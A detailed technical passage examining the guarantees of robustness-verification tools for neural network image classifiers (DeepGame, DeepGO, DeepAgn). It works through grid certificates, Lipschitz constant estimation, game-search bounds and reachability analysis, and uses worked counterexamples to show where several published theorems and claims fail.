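The theorem is still true, but it applies only when the answer is "greater than d". It can certify a ball as safe if every grid image in the region has the original label and a large enough margin. It doesn't bound the difference between the true radius and the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid, as an error bound should. Theorem 2 has the same limit, because its condition also implies that every grid image has the original label, so no feature has an adversarial example on the grid.

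### A bracket that does work

A grid can still give valid upper and lower bounds on the maximum safe radius if they come from separate tests. The upper bound is the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid. The lower bound is the largest distance out to which every grid image satisfies the condition, minus the covering radius.

The grid images in the band between the two have the correct label but too small a margin. The margin falls to zero at a class boundary, so any grid image closer to the boundary than the covering radius fails the condition. Loose Lipschitz constants widen the band, and a finer grid narrows it. In ordinary cases, both bounds approach the maximum safe radius as τ goes to zero. However, the user has to compute both bounds to learn the width of the interval, which Theorem 1 was supposed to give in advance.

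The required margin can be large even for small images. On a grid with steps of one grey level, the L2 covering radius for an MNIST digit is 14/255, or about 0.055. If H is 10, every grid image in the certified region needs a margin of at least 0.55. If H is above about 18, the required margin exceeds 1 and no image can pass, so the grid needs steps finer than a grey level. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the required margin exceeds 1 once H is above about 1.3.

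### Later statements of the theorem

Wu's 2020 thesis repeats Theorem 1 as Theorem 6, with the same condition and error bound. A sentence she added shows how the problem could go unnoticed. The quantity n^(1/k) · τ is the distance between opposite corners of a grid cube, but Wu calls it the "grid width" and describes it as the distance between two neighbouring grid points. Neighbours are only τ apart, which for an MNIST digit in L2 is 1/28 of that distance. If neighbours were as far apart as Wu says, each ball would stop halfway to the next grid image, and a change of label between the two images would not look like a problem.

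The thesis does correct a different error in the journal paper, which gives the number of grid points as inversely proportional to the Lipschitz constant. The thesis makes it proportional, but the number actually grows much faster, because doubling the constant halves the permitted step and so multiplies the number of grid points by about 2ⁿ.

Huang's lecture slides, *Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, also present the theorem unchanged. They introduce the condition on τ as the one that makes the grid radius equal to the maximum safe radius. That would be stronger than the theorem, which allows the two radii to differ by one covering radius.

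For videos, Wu adapts the argument in Theorem 11 by laying the grid over the optical flow instead of the pixels. Her condition on the step omits the factor of 2, so it is stricter than the one for images. The proof also has a gap, because the Lipschitz constants limit how fast confidences change with distance between videos, while the grid measures distance between flows. Wu notes that the relation between these two distances depends on how the flow is extracted, and she leaves it open. Without a bound on it, a small step in the flow could correspond to a large change in the video, and the constants would not guarantee that the label stays the same.

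### Where the Lipschitz constants come from

Everything so far takes the constants as given, which Wu names in her thesis as the key potential limitation of her methods. A constant that is too large only makes the certified radius smaller, but one that is too small invalidates the proof. If the true H is 20 and the user believes it is 10, the digit above appears safe out to 0.09, but the argument supports only 0.045.

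The simplest valid method multiplies the norms of the layers' weight matrices. A matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two inputs. A ReLU never stretches a difference, so the product is an upper bound on how much the whole network can stretch one. The bound is often loose, because the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the direction that the next one stretches most. Suppose the first layer doubles one value and halves another, and the second layer does the reverse. Each has norm 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together never enlarge a difference, so the true constant is 1. A certificate that used the product would give a radius four times too small, and such losses can multiply in a deep network.

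Programs usually find a layer's L2 norm by power iteration, which repeatedly applies the matrix and its transpose to a vector until the vector settles in the direction the matrix stretches most. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, calls the method lightweight but warns that the bounds become loose when multiplied across layers. The stretch measured on any one vector cannot exceed the norm, so stopping early gives a slight underestimate. For a strict proof, the program has to add a proven allowance for this error.

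Local methods improve on the product by bounding the slope only in the region around one image. A ReLU whose input stays negative throughout that region has slope 0, so it transmits no change, and one whose input stays positive has slope 1. Only the remaining ReLUs need the full range from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues suggest taking DeepGame's constants from FastLin/FastLip or CROWN, which analyse the network layer by layer, or from DeepGO, which adapts its constants during the search. A local constant is valid only inside its region, so for the grid argument the region has to include the covering balls that extend beyond d.

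*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) presents a method of this kind. At each layer, it computes which values the images in the region can produce and uses them to narrow the slope range of every unit. It passes a matrix to the next layer that records how the earlier layers interact. This keeps some of the information about direction that the product of norms discards, and avoids a single large calculation for the whole network.

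LipSDP, a method from 2019, treats all the layers jointly. It expresses the slope limits of the units as conditions on a matrix, then looks for the smallest constant that satisfies them. This is a semidefinite programme, an optimisation problem that standard solvers can handle but that takes a lot of computation for large networks. The most general version of LipSDP, which allowed a full matrix of multipliers, came with a proof but turned out to have counterexamples. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) restates the theorem with a diagonal matrix, which avoids the counterexamples and still gives tighter bounds than the product of norms.

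CLEVER estimates the constant by sampling. It measures how steeply the confidences change at many random images near the original, then uses extreme value theory to estimate the steepest slope. The review finds that this works on large networks and often gives tight estimates, but provides no formal certificate. Random sampling can miss a small region where the slope is steeper, just as random noise can miss adversarial examples.

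| Method | What it returns | Can it support a proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | Upper bound for all images, often loose | Yes, with proven bounds on each norm |
| Local slope bounds, such as ECLipsE-Gen-Local | Upper bound within a region | Yes, within that region |
| LipSDP with a diagonal matrix | Upper bound for all images | Yes |
| LipMIP | Exact constant for ReLU networks on a bounded region | Yes |
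| CLEVER | Statistical estimate | No |

LipMIP, from 2020, computes the exact Lipschitz constant by encoding the on and off states of the ReLUs as integer variables. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, LipSDP and LipMIP give much stronger guarantees than less demanding methods but take far more computation. The exact constant is the best choice for a small ReLU network, but a layer-by-layer local bound is more realistic for a larger one and will usually certify a larger radius than the product of norms.

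All the methods in the table that can support a proof need the network's weights. Wu and colleagues describe DeepGame as mainly a black-box method that needs only a Lipschitz constant, but a user who can only query the network can't obtain a proven one. Querying two images shows only that the constant is at least as large as the slope between them. No finite number of queries can rule out a steeper slope elsewhere, so someone with access to the weights has to supply the constant before a black-box search can prove anything.

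## Raising the lower bound by game search

DeepGame computes upper and lower bounds on the maximum safe radius and gradually tightens both. To lower the upper bound, it searches for adversarial examples using Monte Carlo tree search, a method taken from SafeCV. To raise the lower bound, it runs a second search that works outwards from the original image and checks that the nearest images keep their label. Wu and colleagues use A* in this second search for the maximum safe radius and alpha-beta pruning for feature robustness, because the two quantities correspond to different games.

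### The cooperative and the competitive game

Both games follow the pattern of the SafeCV game. Player I picks a feature of the image, and player II raises or lowers one dimension of that feature by one step of size tau. The reward is the distance between the final image and the original, rather than the inverse of that distance as in SafeCV, and player II always tries to minimize it.

In the cooperative game, player I has the same goal as player II, so the best play ends at the nearest adversarial example on the grid. The reward for that play is the grid radius (Wu et al., Theorem 3).

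In the competitive game, player I tries to make the distance large by picking features in which the label is hard to change. Theorem 4 states that the best achievable reward is then the feature robustness of the image on the grid. This is false for the full version of feature robustness, because that version lets player II make a change of any size within the chosen feature before player I chooses again, while the game allows only one step.

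Suppose an image has two pixels, each its own feature, and the label changes as soon as either pixel is two steps from its original value. The feature robustness is 2τ, because player II can move the chosen pixel two steps at once. In the game, player I picks the first pixel, lets player II move it one step, and then switches to the second. Once both pixels are one step from their original values, the next move produces an adversarial example at an L1 distance of 3τ. The proof of Theorem 4 assumes that the order of the moves does not matter, but here player I increases the distance by switching pixels before player II can move the first one a second step.

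A lower bound on the value of this game is therefore not always a lower bound on feature robustness. The search Wu describes for the experiments avoids this problem. It uses the simpler version of feature robustness, bounding the radius of each feature separately and taking the largest.

### A* search

A* is a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes. It keeps a list of places it has reached but not yet explored. For each place, it estimates the length of the whole route by adding the distance so far to a guess at the distance remaining, then continues from the place with the smallest estimate. The guess comes from a heuristic, which the textbook chapter *3.6 Informed (Heuristic) Search* calls admissible if it never exceeds the length of the shortest path to a goal. On a road map, the straight-line distance is admissible because no road is shorter.

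The result is a proof because the estimates are admissible, meaning they never exceed the true lengths. When A* selects a goal, every other place on the list has an estimate at least as large as the goal's, so no shorter route remains.

In DeepGame, the places are images and the goals are adversarial examples. The heuristic is the plain Lipschitz certificate g/H, the distance within which the label can't change. For an image x′ reached from the original x, the estimate is

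estimate(x′) = ‖x′ − x‖ + g(x′) / H

In each round, the program takes the image with the smallest estimate, raises and lowers each of its dimensions by tau, and runs the network on the resulting images. It then adds these images to the list with their estimates. Images near a class boundary have small margins and therefore small estimates, so the search moves towards them.

If H is larger than necessary, the heuristic shrinks and the program has to examine more images, but the proof still holds. If H is too small, the heuristic can exceed the true remaining distance, and the first adversarial example that A* selects may not be the nearest. Wu accepted this risk when comparing DeepGame with CW, JSMA and other attacks. He multiplied the heuristic by a constant to direct the search to images where an adversarial example was more likely, so the search no longer gave a lower bound.

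### Two expansions on a three-pixel image

Take a grey image with pixels p, q and r, where p and q form one feature and r forms another. Distances are in L1, tau is 0.1, and the margin starts at 0.35. Each upward step in p lowers the margin by 0.2, and each upward step in q lowers it by 0.05. Downward steps raise it by the same amounts, and r has no effect. The margin changes by at most 2 per unit of L1 distance, but suppose the user can prove only that H is at most 2.5. The estimate for the original image is then 0.35 / 2.5 = 0.14.

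The first expansion changes each pixel by one step in each direction:

| Change | Distance | Margin | Margin / H | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p up | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| p down | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| q up | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| q down | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| r up or down | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

None of these images is adversarial. The smallest estimate is 0.16, so there is no adversarial example on the grid within that distance. The program continues from the image with p raised:

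| Change | Distance | Margin | Margin / H | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p up twice | 0.2 | label changes | none | 0.20 |
| p up, q up | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| p up, q down | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| p up, r up or down | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.26 |

Lowering p again would only lead back to the original. The smallest estimate on the list is now 0.20, for an adversarial example. The next smallest is 0.22, for the image with q raised, so no other path can lead to a nearer adversarial example. The grid radius is 0.2, and A* found it by running the network on 11 of the 24 altered grid images within that distance.

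The maximum safe radius is smaller than 0.2, because raising p by 0.175 brings the margin to zero and any further increase changes the label. A* doesn't test increases between 0.1 and 0.2 because it changes p in steps of 0.1. Its result of 0.2 is therefore correct for the grid but too large as a lower bound for all real-valued images.

The grid condition from Theorem 1 does not hold here. The L1 covering radius is ½ × 3 × 0.1 = 0.15, so each grid image would need a margin of at least 2.5 × 0.15 = 0.375, and even the original has only 0.35. The lower bound for all real-valued images remains 0.14, the value the program had before it made any change.

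### Steps and distances

DeepGame bases its lower bound on the depth of the search tree, which is the number of moves from the original image, rather than reporting the smallest estimate. Once it has explored every image up to a given depth without finding an adversarial one, it reports the distance of that depth as the lower bound. Wu and colleagues justify this in the accepted version of their paper by stating that all nodes at one depth are equally far from the original, and Wu repeats the statement in the thesis.

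In L1 this is true as long as no move undoes an earlier one and no pixel reaches the end of its range. When a step would take a pixel past 0 or 1, the program stops it there, so the step is shorter than τ. In L2 it is false, because two steps on one pixel give a distance of 2τ, while one step on each of two pixels gives √2 × τ, or about 1.41τ. In L-infinity, the same two distances are 2τ and τ.

The following table assumes full-length steps and an image with more than t dimensions. The last column gives the distance within which a complete search to depth t rules out adversarial examples on the grid.

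| Norm | Distance of images t steps away | Ruled out on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | tτ | nearer than (t + 1)τ |
| L2 | between √t × τ and tτ | nearer than √(t + 1) × τ |
| L-infinity | between τ and tτ | nearer than τ |

Suppose the program has completed three levels in L2 and uses 3τ as the distance of the third. An image with four pixels changed by one step each is only 2τ from the original, and the program has not checked it, so the correct bound is 2τ. In L-infinity, the search rules out nothing at any depth the program could complete, because every altered grid image is already at least τ from the original.

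The A* estimate has a related fault. It adds the remaining distance to the distance so far, but in L2 the direct distance from the original to the final image can be shorter than that sum. Suppose an image has a margin of 0.39, which falls by 0.2 for each upward step in either of two pixels, with tau again 0.1. The steepest slope in L2 is 2√2, or about 2.83, which we can take as H. After one step in either pixel, the margin is 0.19 and the estimate is 0.1 + 0.19 / 2.83 = 0.167. Every other image on the list has a larger estimate, so 0.167 looks like a lower bound. But one step in each pixel lowers the margin to −0.01, and that adversarial example is only 0.141 from the original.

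Lemma 9, the claim that the heuristic is admissible, is correct about the distance from the current image to an adversarial example. The error comes from adding that distance to the length of the first part of the route, as if the norm measured path length. This error could also make A* return a more distant adversarial example before the nearest one.

The estimate is easy to repair if the program never reverses a step. In L2, the estimate should be √(D² + h²), where D is the distance so far and h is the heuristic. In the example this gives √(0.1² + 0.067²) = 0.120, which is below 0.141. In L-infinity the estimate should be the larger of D and h, and in L1 the sum is already correct.

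### Alpha-beta pruning

A* suits the cooperative game because both players want the shortest route. In the competitive game their aims conflict, so Wu and colleagues use alpha-beta pruning, a method from programs that play games such as chess. It stores alpha, the best result that player I has secured so far, and beta, the lowest result that player II has found in the feature under examination. When beta is no larger than alpha, player I would never choose that feature, so the program can stop examining it.

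In the earlier picture of a cat outdoors, the smallest adversarial changes were three pixels in the sky, four in the trees, three in the cat and five in the grass. Suppose the program searches the trees first and sets alpha to 4. It then searches the sky and finds an adversarial example with three changed pixels. Player I can already choose the trees, which require four, so the program can stop searching the sky without checking whether two pixels would be enough. It stops searching the cat for the same reason. In the grass it finds no adversarial example with four or fewer changed pixels, and alpha rises to 5.

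The order in which the program searches the features affects how much work it does. If it had started with the grass, it could have stopped searching each of the other features at the first adversarial example with five or fewer changed pixels. But the order doesn't reduce the work on the grass itself, because that feature determines the answer and the program has to rule out every change to it of up to four pixels.

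The printed algorithm leaves out the comparison between alpha and beta, which appears only in the surrounding text. Implemented as printed, the algorithm would search every feature in full.

Because feature robustness is the largest of the features' radii, a lower bound on any one of them is also a lower bound on feature robustness. The search can therefore return a valid lower bound for the grid after examining a single feature, and improve it later if it finds a more resistant one. An upper bound requires an adversarial example in every feature.

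Alpha-beta pruning doesn't use margins or Lipschitz constants. Unlike A*, it can't use the network's confidence on images near the original to skip them. The constants matter only for extending the result from the grid to all real-valued images.

### The handwritten 4

Wu ran the experiments on a Linux server with NVIDIA GeForce GTX TITAN Black graphics cards. The main example of the cooperative game is a handwritten 4 from MNIST, with distances measured in the L2 norm. After a few rounds, the upper bound on the maximum safe radius was 2.84 and the lower bound was 0.012.

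The upper bound is about 237 times the lower bound. Turning eight pixels from black to white gives an L2 distance of 2.83, almost the same as the upper bound. The lower bound of 0.012 allows a change of three grey levels in one pixel, or of one grey level in each of nine pixels. Wu and colleagues present the run as showing that the bounds converge. The bounds did move closer together, but they don't establish whether this digit is robust to any change that a person would notice.

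The lower bound rises slowly because each new level of the tree is much larger than the last. A 784-pixel image has up to 1,568 images one step away and about 1.2 million two steps away. A round of Monte Carlo tree search typically took minutes. A round of A* also took minutes at first, but could take hours as the tree grew.

Wu's account of the run omits the step size and the Lipschitz constants, so a reader can't reproduce the 0.012 or check the grid condition. The bound rose during the search, so its final value depends on the search as well as on the certificate for the original image. It should therefore be read as a statement about images that differ from the 4 by whole steps of size tau. Because the distances are in L2, that reading also assumes that the program used the nearest image at each depth when it converted depth to distance.

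Even if the grid condition holds, extending such a bound to every real-valued image requires subtracting the covering radius of 14τ. A complete search to depth t rules out adversarial grid images nearer than √(t + 1) × τ, which doesn't exceed 14τ until t reaches 196. A computer can finish only two or three levels, so the extended bound is negative.

For real-valued images, the remaining guarantee is the plain certificate g/H, computed from a single run of the network on the original 4. If the margin g is 0.9 and H is 75, the certificate is 0.012. Proving any smaller value of H for this network would give a better lower bound than the published one without a search.

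### The ship and the speed limit sign

For the competitive game, Wu and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 picture of a ship, divided into ten features by saliency. Each round of Monte Carlo tree search looks for nearer adversarial examples in all ten features. The largest of the ten distances is the upper bound on feature robustness:

| Round | Most resistant feature so far | Upper bound (L2) |
|---|---|---|
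| 1 | feature 4 | 2.38 |
| 2 | feature 8 | 1.94 |
| 3 | feature 9 | 1.75 |

The feature ranked most resistant changes from round to round because the search keeps finding closer adversarial examples in it.

Alpha-beta pruning raised the lower bound for feature 4 from 0.42 to 0.56 in three rounds. This is consistent with the 0.48 in Wu's summary of the run, because a feature with no adversarial example within 0.56 has none within 0.48. On the grid, feature robustness lies between 0.56 and 1.75, so the upper bound is about three times the lower.

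This gap is far narrower than the one for the 4, but the comparison is misleading. The ship image has 3,072 dimensions, so ten equal features would have about 307 each. With steps of one grey level, changing each dimension in one feature by at most one step would already produce 3³⁰⁷ images, or about 10¹⁴⁶, all within an L2 distance of 0.07. Alpha-beta pruning has no heuristic for skipping them. To reach 0.56 in three rounds, the program must have taken much larger steps and left the images between them unexamined. The lower bound of 0.56 therefore applies only to a coarse grid, and a change between two grid points could still alter the label at a smaller distance.

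The search on a single feature took seconds to minutes when the feature was small and sometimes hours when it was large.

The last run used a 70 speed limit sign, again divided into ten features. Changing a single pixel in any of the first five features was enough to make the network misread the sign. Feature 1 became fragile above an L1 distance of 0.79. In at least one of the other features, however, Monte Carlo tree search found no adversarial example. Wu and colleagues count this as a win for player I and describe the feature as robust.

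That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because an unfinished Monte Carlo tree search shows only that an attack of a certain length found no adversarial example by changing the feature. To prove that the feature is robust on the grid, alpha-beta pruning would have to check every combination of steps within it up to d. Wu gives no such lower bound for this feature.

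## Computing the range of a network's output

DeepGO, which appeared in the same year as DeepGame, treats the network as a function on a box of real-valued images and looks for the function's lowest and highest values there. It uses the results so far to choose the next image to try, and a Lipschitz constant to bound how much the function can change between the images it has tried. DeepGame instead checks images on a grid and needs a separate argument for the images in between.

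Ruan and colleagues use the term reachability analysis for computing the range of a network's output over a box of inputs. The box gives each input dimension an interval, which may be a single value for pixels that must stay fixed. A network built from the usual layers is continuous, so its output can take every value between its minimum and maximum over the box.

### From a range to a verdict

The user chooses which function of the outputs to study, such as the confidence in one class or that class's value before softmax. For safety, the natural choice is the original label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. If the minimum of this difference over the box is above zero, every image in the box has the original label.

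Ruan and colleagues state this the other way round, as the condition that the largest lead of any class over the original label is at most zero. Their formula also compares the original label with itself, which always gives a lead of zero. The maximum is therefore exactly zero for every safe box, and a search with any margin of error can't distinguish that from a slightly positive value. Leaving the original label out of the comparison fixes this.

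The search stops at a tolerance ε, and the published definition requires each reported minimum or maximum to be within ε of the true value. A reported minimum lead above ε therefore proves safety, one below −ε proves that an adversarial example exists, and a value in between is inconclusive. The preprint limits the error on only one side, which would allow a reported minimum far above the true one.

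### Why the usual layers have a Lipschitz constant

If the slope of a function never exceeds some number, that number is a Lipschitz constant for the function. Szegedy and colleagues showed that ReLU and max-pooling layers have Lipschitz constants, and Ruan and colleagues then showed the same for sigmoid, hyperbolic tangent and softmax layers. A sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so a layer that applies it to weighted sums has a constant of at most 1/4 times the norm of its weight matrix. The theorem of Ruan and colleagues gives 1/2 instead of 1/4, which is valid but twice as large as necessary. A hyperbolic tangent's slope is at most 1, so the constant for its layer is at most the norm itself. The product of the layers' constants is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network.

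The printed softmax formula uses the layer's inputs where it should use the output confidences. When the inputs are all close to zero, it therefore gives a Lipschitz constant close to zero, although the confidences can change quickly there. Raising the input for one class actually raises that class's confidence p at the rate p(1 − p) and lowers another class's confidence q at the rate pq. Neither rate can exceed 1/4, so the conclusion that softmax is Lipschitz continuous still holds.

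### The search along one dimension

Let one pixel vary between 0 and 1, let w be the lead of the original label, and let K be a Lipschitz constant for w. If the network gives the value w(a) at a, then w can't fall below a line that slopes down from that point at rate K. Two neighbouring samples a and b give two such lines, which meet in a V. The lowest point of the V lies at

position = (a + b)/2 − (w(b) − w(a)) / 2K

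depth = (w(a) + w(b))/2 − K(b − a)/2

Together, the Vs form a saw-tooth curve that lies on or below w. The tip of its lowest tooth is a lower bound on the minimum of w, and the smallest value sampled so far is an upper bound. DeepGO runs the network at the position of that tip, replaces the tooth with two shallower ones, and repeats until the two bounds are within ε of each other. Ruan and colleagues take the idea from work on global optimisation that goes back to Piyavskii in 1972.

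Suppose w(x) = 0.2 + (x − 0.7)². Its steepest slope on the interval is 1.4, so K = 2 is valid. The true minimum is 0.2, at x = 0.7.

| New sample | w there | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.69 and 0.29 | −0.51 | 0.29 |
| 0.60 | 0.21 | −0.15 | 0.21 |
| 0.42 | 0.278 | −0.15 | 0.21 |
| 0.78 | 0.206 | 0.028 | 0.206 |

After five runs of the network the lower bound is positive, so the label can't change anywhere on the interval. A user who only needs to know whether the label can change could stop here, but finding the minimum to within 0.01 takes more runs.

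The lower bound did not move when the search sampled 0.42. Each sample replaces one tooth with two equally deep ones, so the bound rises only after the search has sampled at both. Ruan and colleagues say that it rises at every step, which is wrong but harmless. Their convergence proof also assumes that the samples eventually fill the interval, but the search leaves gaps where w is high.

A simpler argument shows that the search must stop. While the gap between the bounds exceeds ε, each new sample lies more than ε/K from every earlier one. An interval of length 1 can hold at most K/ε + 1 such samples, which is 201 when K = 2 and ε = 0.01.

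### Several dimensions

With two free pixels, p and q, DeepGO searches over p. For each value of p it tries, it runs a complete search over q to find the lowest w. A third pixel adds a search inside every search over q, and so on. The nested search works with the same K at every level because the lowest w over q changes no faster with p than w itself does.

The number of network runs multiplies with each free pixel. Every search begins by evaluating the two ends of its interval, so n free pixels need at least 2ⁿ runs, which is 256 for eight pixels and about 10²³⁶ for a full MNIST digit. With ten samples per search, eight pixels take 100 million runs. Ruan and colleagues describe an adaptive version that keeps all unfinished searches open and always continues the most promising one. This reduces the number of runs when large parts of the box can clearly be ignored, but growth is still exponential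 in the worst case.

Errors also add up. Each inner search finds its minimum only to within a tolerance, and the outer search uses these inexact values. Ruan and colleagues show that the total error grows linearly with the number of levels, so eight levels with a tolerance of 0.05 each can be off by up to 0.4.

### What the complexity result means

Ruan and colleagues prove that reachability is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. The proof turns the logic problem 3-SAT into a reachability question. The task in 3-SAT is to find true and false values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c".

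Their network has one input per variable, positive for true and negative for false. Each clause has a unit that is positive if at least one of the clause's three alternatives holds and zero otherwise. The output layer reverses the signs, and w is the largest output. At any input that satisfies every clause, w is negative. If no such input exists, at least one unit is zero at every input, so w never falls below zero. An algorithm that could always compute the minimum of w quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

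Ruan and colleagues instead say that the puzzle has a solution exactly when w cannot reach zero. The single clause "a or b or c" is a counterexample, because it has a solution but w is zero when all three inputs are −1. The reduction is correct if the test is whether w falls below zero somewhere.

The other half of the proof, that the problem is no harder than NP, also needs repair. Its procedure guesses which dimensions must change and in what order, then optimises them one at a time, which can miss the minimum. For example, if w = 2|p − q| − p and both pixels start at 0, changing either one alone only raises w, but changing both to 1 lowers it to −1. Guessing the whole altered image and running the network on it once avoids this error.

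Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Safety verification for deep neural networks*, stresses that the problem is NP-complete in the number of input dimensions rather than the number of neurons. Ruan and colleagues count this as an advantage over constraint solvers because image networks have many more neurons than inputs. The advantage holds when only a few pixels may change, since a larger network then only makes each run slower. If every pixel of a colour picture may change, the exponent is 150,528, which makes the computation infeasible however many neurons the network has. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) cites a 2021 proof by Sälzer and Lange that reachability is NP-complete even for the simplest networks.

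### Two inputs against SHERLOCK and Reluplex

The first experiment compares DeepGO with two tools that encode a ReLU network as constraints. Reluplex uses a logical solver, and SHERLOCK combines local search with integer programming. Each of the six networks has two inputs and one output, each input ranges from 0 to 10, and ε is 0.01. Ruan and colleagues ran DeepGO on a notebook computer and took the other tools' running times from the SHERLOCK paper, where they were measured on a much more powerful 23-core workstation.

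| Hidden layers | Neurons | SHERLOCK | Reluplex | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 | 200 | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 | 500 | 17.8 s | timeout | 6.8 s |
| 1 | 500 | 7.6 s | timeout | 5.3 s |
| 1 | 1,000 | 7 min 58 s | timeout | 1.8 s |
| 6 | 250 | 9 min 48 s | timeout | 15.1 s |

Ruan and colleagues report that DeepGO is 36 times faster than SHERLOCK on average, but almost all of that advantage comes from the last two of the six networks. On the first four, DeepGO is between 1.4 and 5 times faster. They also report that DeepGO is nearly 100 times faster than Reluplex. This understates the difference because it compares Reluplex's average on the two networks it finished with DeepGO's average on all six. On those two networks, DeepGO is about 680 times faster.

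These times are for networks with only two inputs, and the method's running time grows with the number of inputs, so they are a poor guide to its speed on images. On ACAS Xu, a set of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, DeepGO performed about as well as BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier from the same period, and better than Reluplex and two other constraint-based tools.

### Eight pixels of a digit

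For the image experiments, Ruan and colleagues trained seven convolutional networks with 5 to 19 layers on MNIST digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. Test accuracy ranged from 95 to 99 per cent. They chose 20 digits and marked four features by hand, each with eight pixels. The pixels in a feature could take any value from black to white while the other 188 stayed fixed. They set ε to 0.05.

One network classified an image of a 0 with 99.95 per cent confidence. DeepGO computed that changes to one feature could move that confidence only between 74.36 and 99.98 per cent. Confidences add up to 100 per cent, so no other class could exceed 25.64 per cent, and Ruan and colleagues call the feature "guaranteed to be safe". They do not say whether the error of 0.05 was the total or the tolerance at each of the eight levels. The conclusion holds if it was the total, but not if it applied at each level,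 because the true minimum could then be as low as 34.36 per cent.

For a 9 and another feature, two of the seven networks were safe, and the confidence of the better one never fell below 94.2 per cent. The deepest network's confidence fell to 1.8 per cent, and it classified the digit as an 8. No network was safe for every digit and feature, and the safest had an intermediate depth. In all the networks, two of the four features were much easier to exploit than the other two.

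A safe verdict here covers every change to eight chosen pixels, including changes far too large for DeepGame to search exhaustively. It does not bound the maximum safe radius of the digit, because it does not cover even a slight change to a ninth pixel. Ruan and colleagues write that DeepGO can handle state-of-the-art networks with millions of neurons, but they did not test any on ImageNet pictures and list that as future work.

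### From a range to a safe radius

An L-infinity ball is a box, so a tool that computes ranges can also bound the maximum safe radius. The tool takes the box that extends a distance r on either side of every pixel value, limited to the range from black to white, and computes the original label's smallest lead over any other label. If this lead is positive, r is a lower bound on the maximum safe radius. If it is negative, the image where it occurs is an adversarial example, and r is an upper bound.

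Suppose the lowest lead is −0.10 at r = 0.5. Bisection then gives 0.21 at r = 0.25, 0.04 at 0.375 and −0.03 at 0.4375. All four values are further from zero than the tolerance of 0.01, so the maximum safe radius lies between 0.375 and 0.4375. Eight such tests narrow an interval of length 1 to about one grey level, unless the lowest lead comes within the tolerance of zero first. A lower bound found this way also holds in L1 and L2, because the largest change to any one pixel value never exceeds the L1 or L2 size of the whole change.

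Zhang, Ruan and colleagues built this binary search into a successor called DeepAgn (*Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks*, 2023). DeepAgn needs only the network's confidences, and it also handles recurrent networks, which process their input as a sequence. For a fixed input length, a recurrent network can be unrolled into an ordinary layered network, so it also has a Lipschitz constant.

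The radius still depends on which inputs are allowed to change. In one case study, Zhang and colleagues report an "exact maximum safe radius" of 0.1591 for a network that sorts one-second sound clips of 8,000 values into 35 categories, but they let only seven of those values vary. The radius for the whole clip can't be larger than 0.1591 and may be far smaller. In another case study, they change six pixels of a scanned word.

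The same caution applies to Zhang and colleagues' comparison of DeepAgn with POPQORN, a verifier for recurrent networks. For one network that classifies MNIST digits, DeepAgn's average radius is 0.52 and POPQORN's is 0.02, while an attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.84. Zhang and colleagues confirm that DeepAgn's running time grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so it cannot have searched whole digits exhaustively. If POPQORN's radii allow every pixel to change, the two tools' radii cover different sets of changes to the image.

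### When the search estimates its own constant

Everything above assumes that K is valid. A loose K is expensive, because ten times the constant can mean ten times as many samples in each dimension, or 10⁸ times as many for eight pixels. Ruan and colleagues therefore let DeepGO estimate K as it goes:

K = η × the steepest slope between neighbouring samples so far

where η is a safety factor greater than 1. They argue that the steepest observed slope approaches the true one as the number of samples grows, so K ends up large enough and the update "does not compromise the convergence".

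This is false, as a one-pixel example shows. Let w fall gradually from 0.5 at x = 0 to 0.4 at x = 1, except for a V-shaped dip between x = 0.3 and x = 0.5 that reaches −0.24 at x = 0.4. A small ReLU network can compute this function, whose true Lipschitz constant is 7.1.

The search samples the two ends and computes a slope of 0.1. With η = 1.5 it sets K to 0.15 and places its next sample at 0.83, where w is 0.417. The slopes are still 0.1, the lower bound is 0.396 and the upper bound is 0.4. The gap is below 0.01, so the search stops and reports a minimum of about 0.4. The pixel appears safe, although setting it to 0.4 changes the label. With the tolerance of 0.05 from the MNIST experiments, the search would have stopped after sampling only the two ends.

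Running the search longer would not help. The next sample in that region falls at 0.69, which leaves a tooth whose lowest point is 0.413 over the interval that contains the dip. This is higher than the 0.4 already found, so the search never samples that interval again. The argument of Ruan and colleagues needs samples everywhere, but a search with too small a K may not take them.

The code that Ruan and colleagues published sets the constant before the search in the comparison with SHERLOCK and Reluplex, but estimates it during the search on the MNIST networks. The 74.36 per cent and the other "safe" verdicts on digits are therefore strong numerical evidence, but not proof. The "unsafe" verdicts are unaffected, because each comes with an image that the network mislabels. Wu and colleagues had proposed DeepGO as a source of constants for DeepGame, but constants estimated this way could not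 support DeepGame's proofs either.

If K has been proven valid, DeepGO's one-dimensional bounds are guaranteed to hold at every step, and its nested bounds are guaranteed to hold once the user subtracts the accumulated tolerance.

DeepAgn keeps the same update rule. Zhang and colleagues also tested fixed values of K. They report that K = 0.1 "gives a false safe radius", while every value they tested from 1 upwards gave the correct radius, and larger values took longer. They treat this as a matter of choosing K well, but a user with only black-box access can't check that choice.

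### Two other successors

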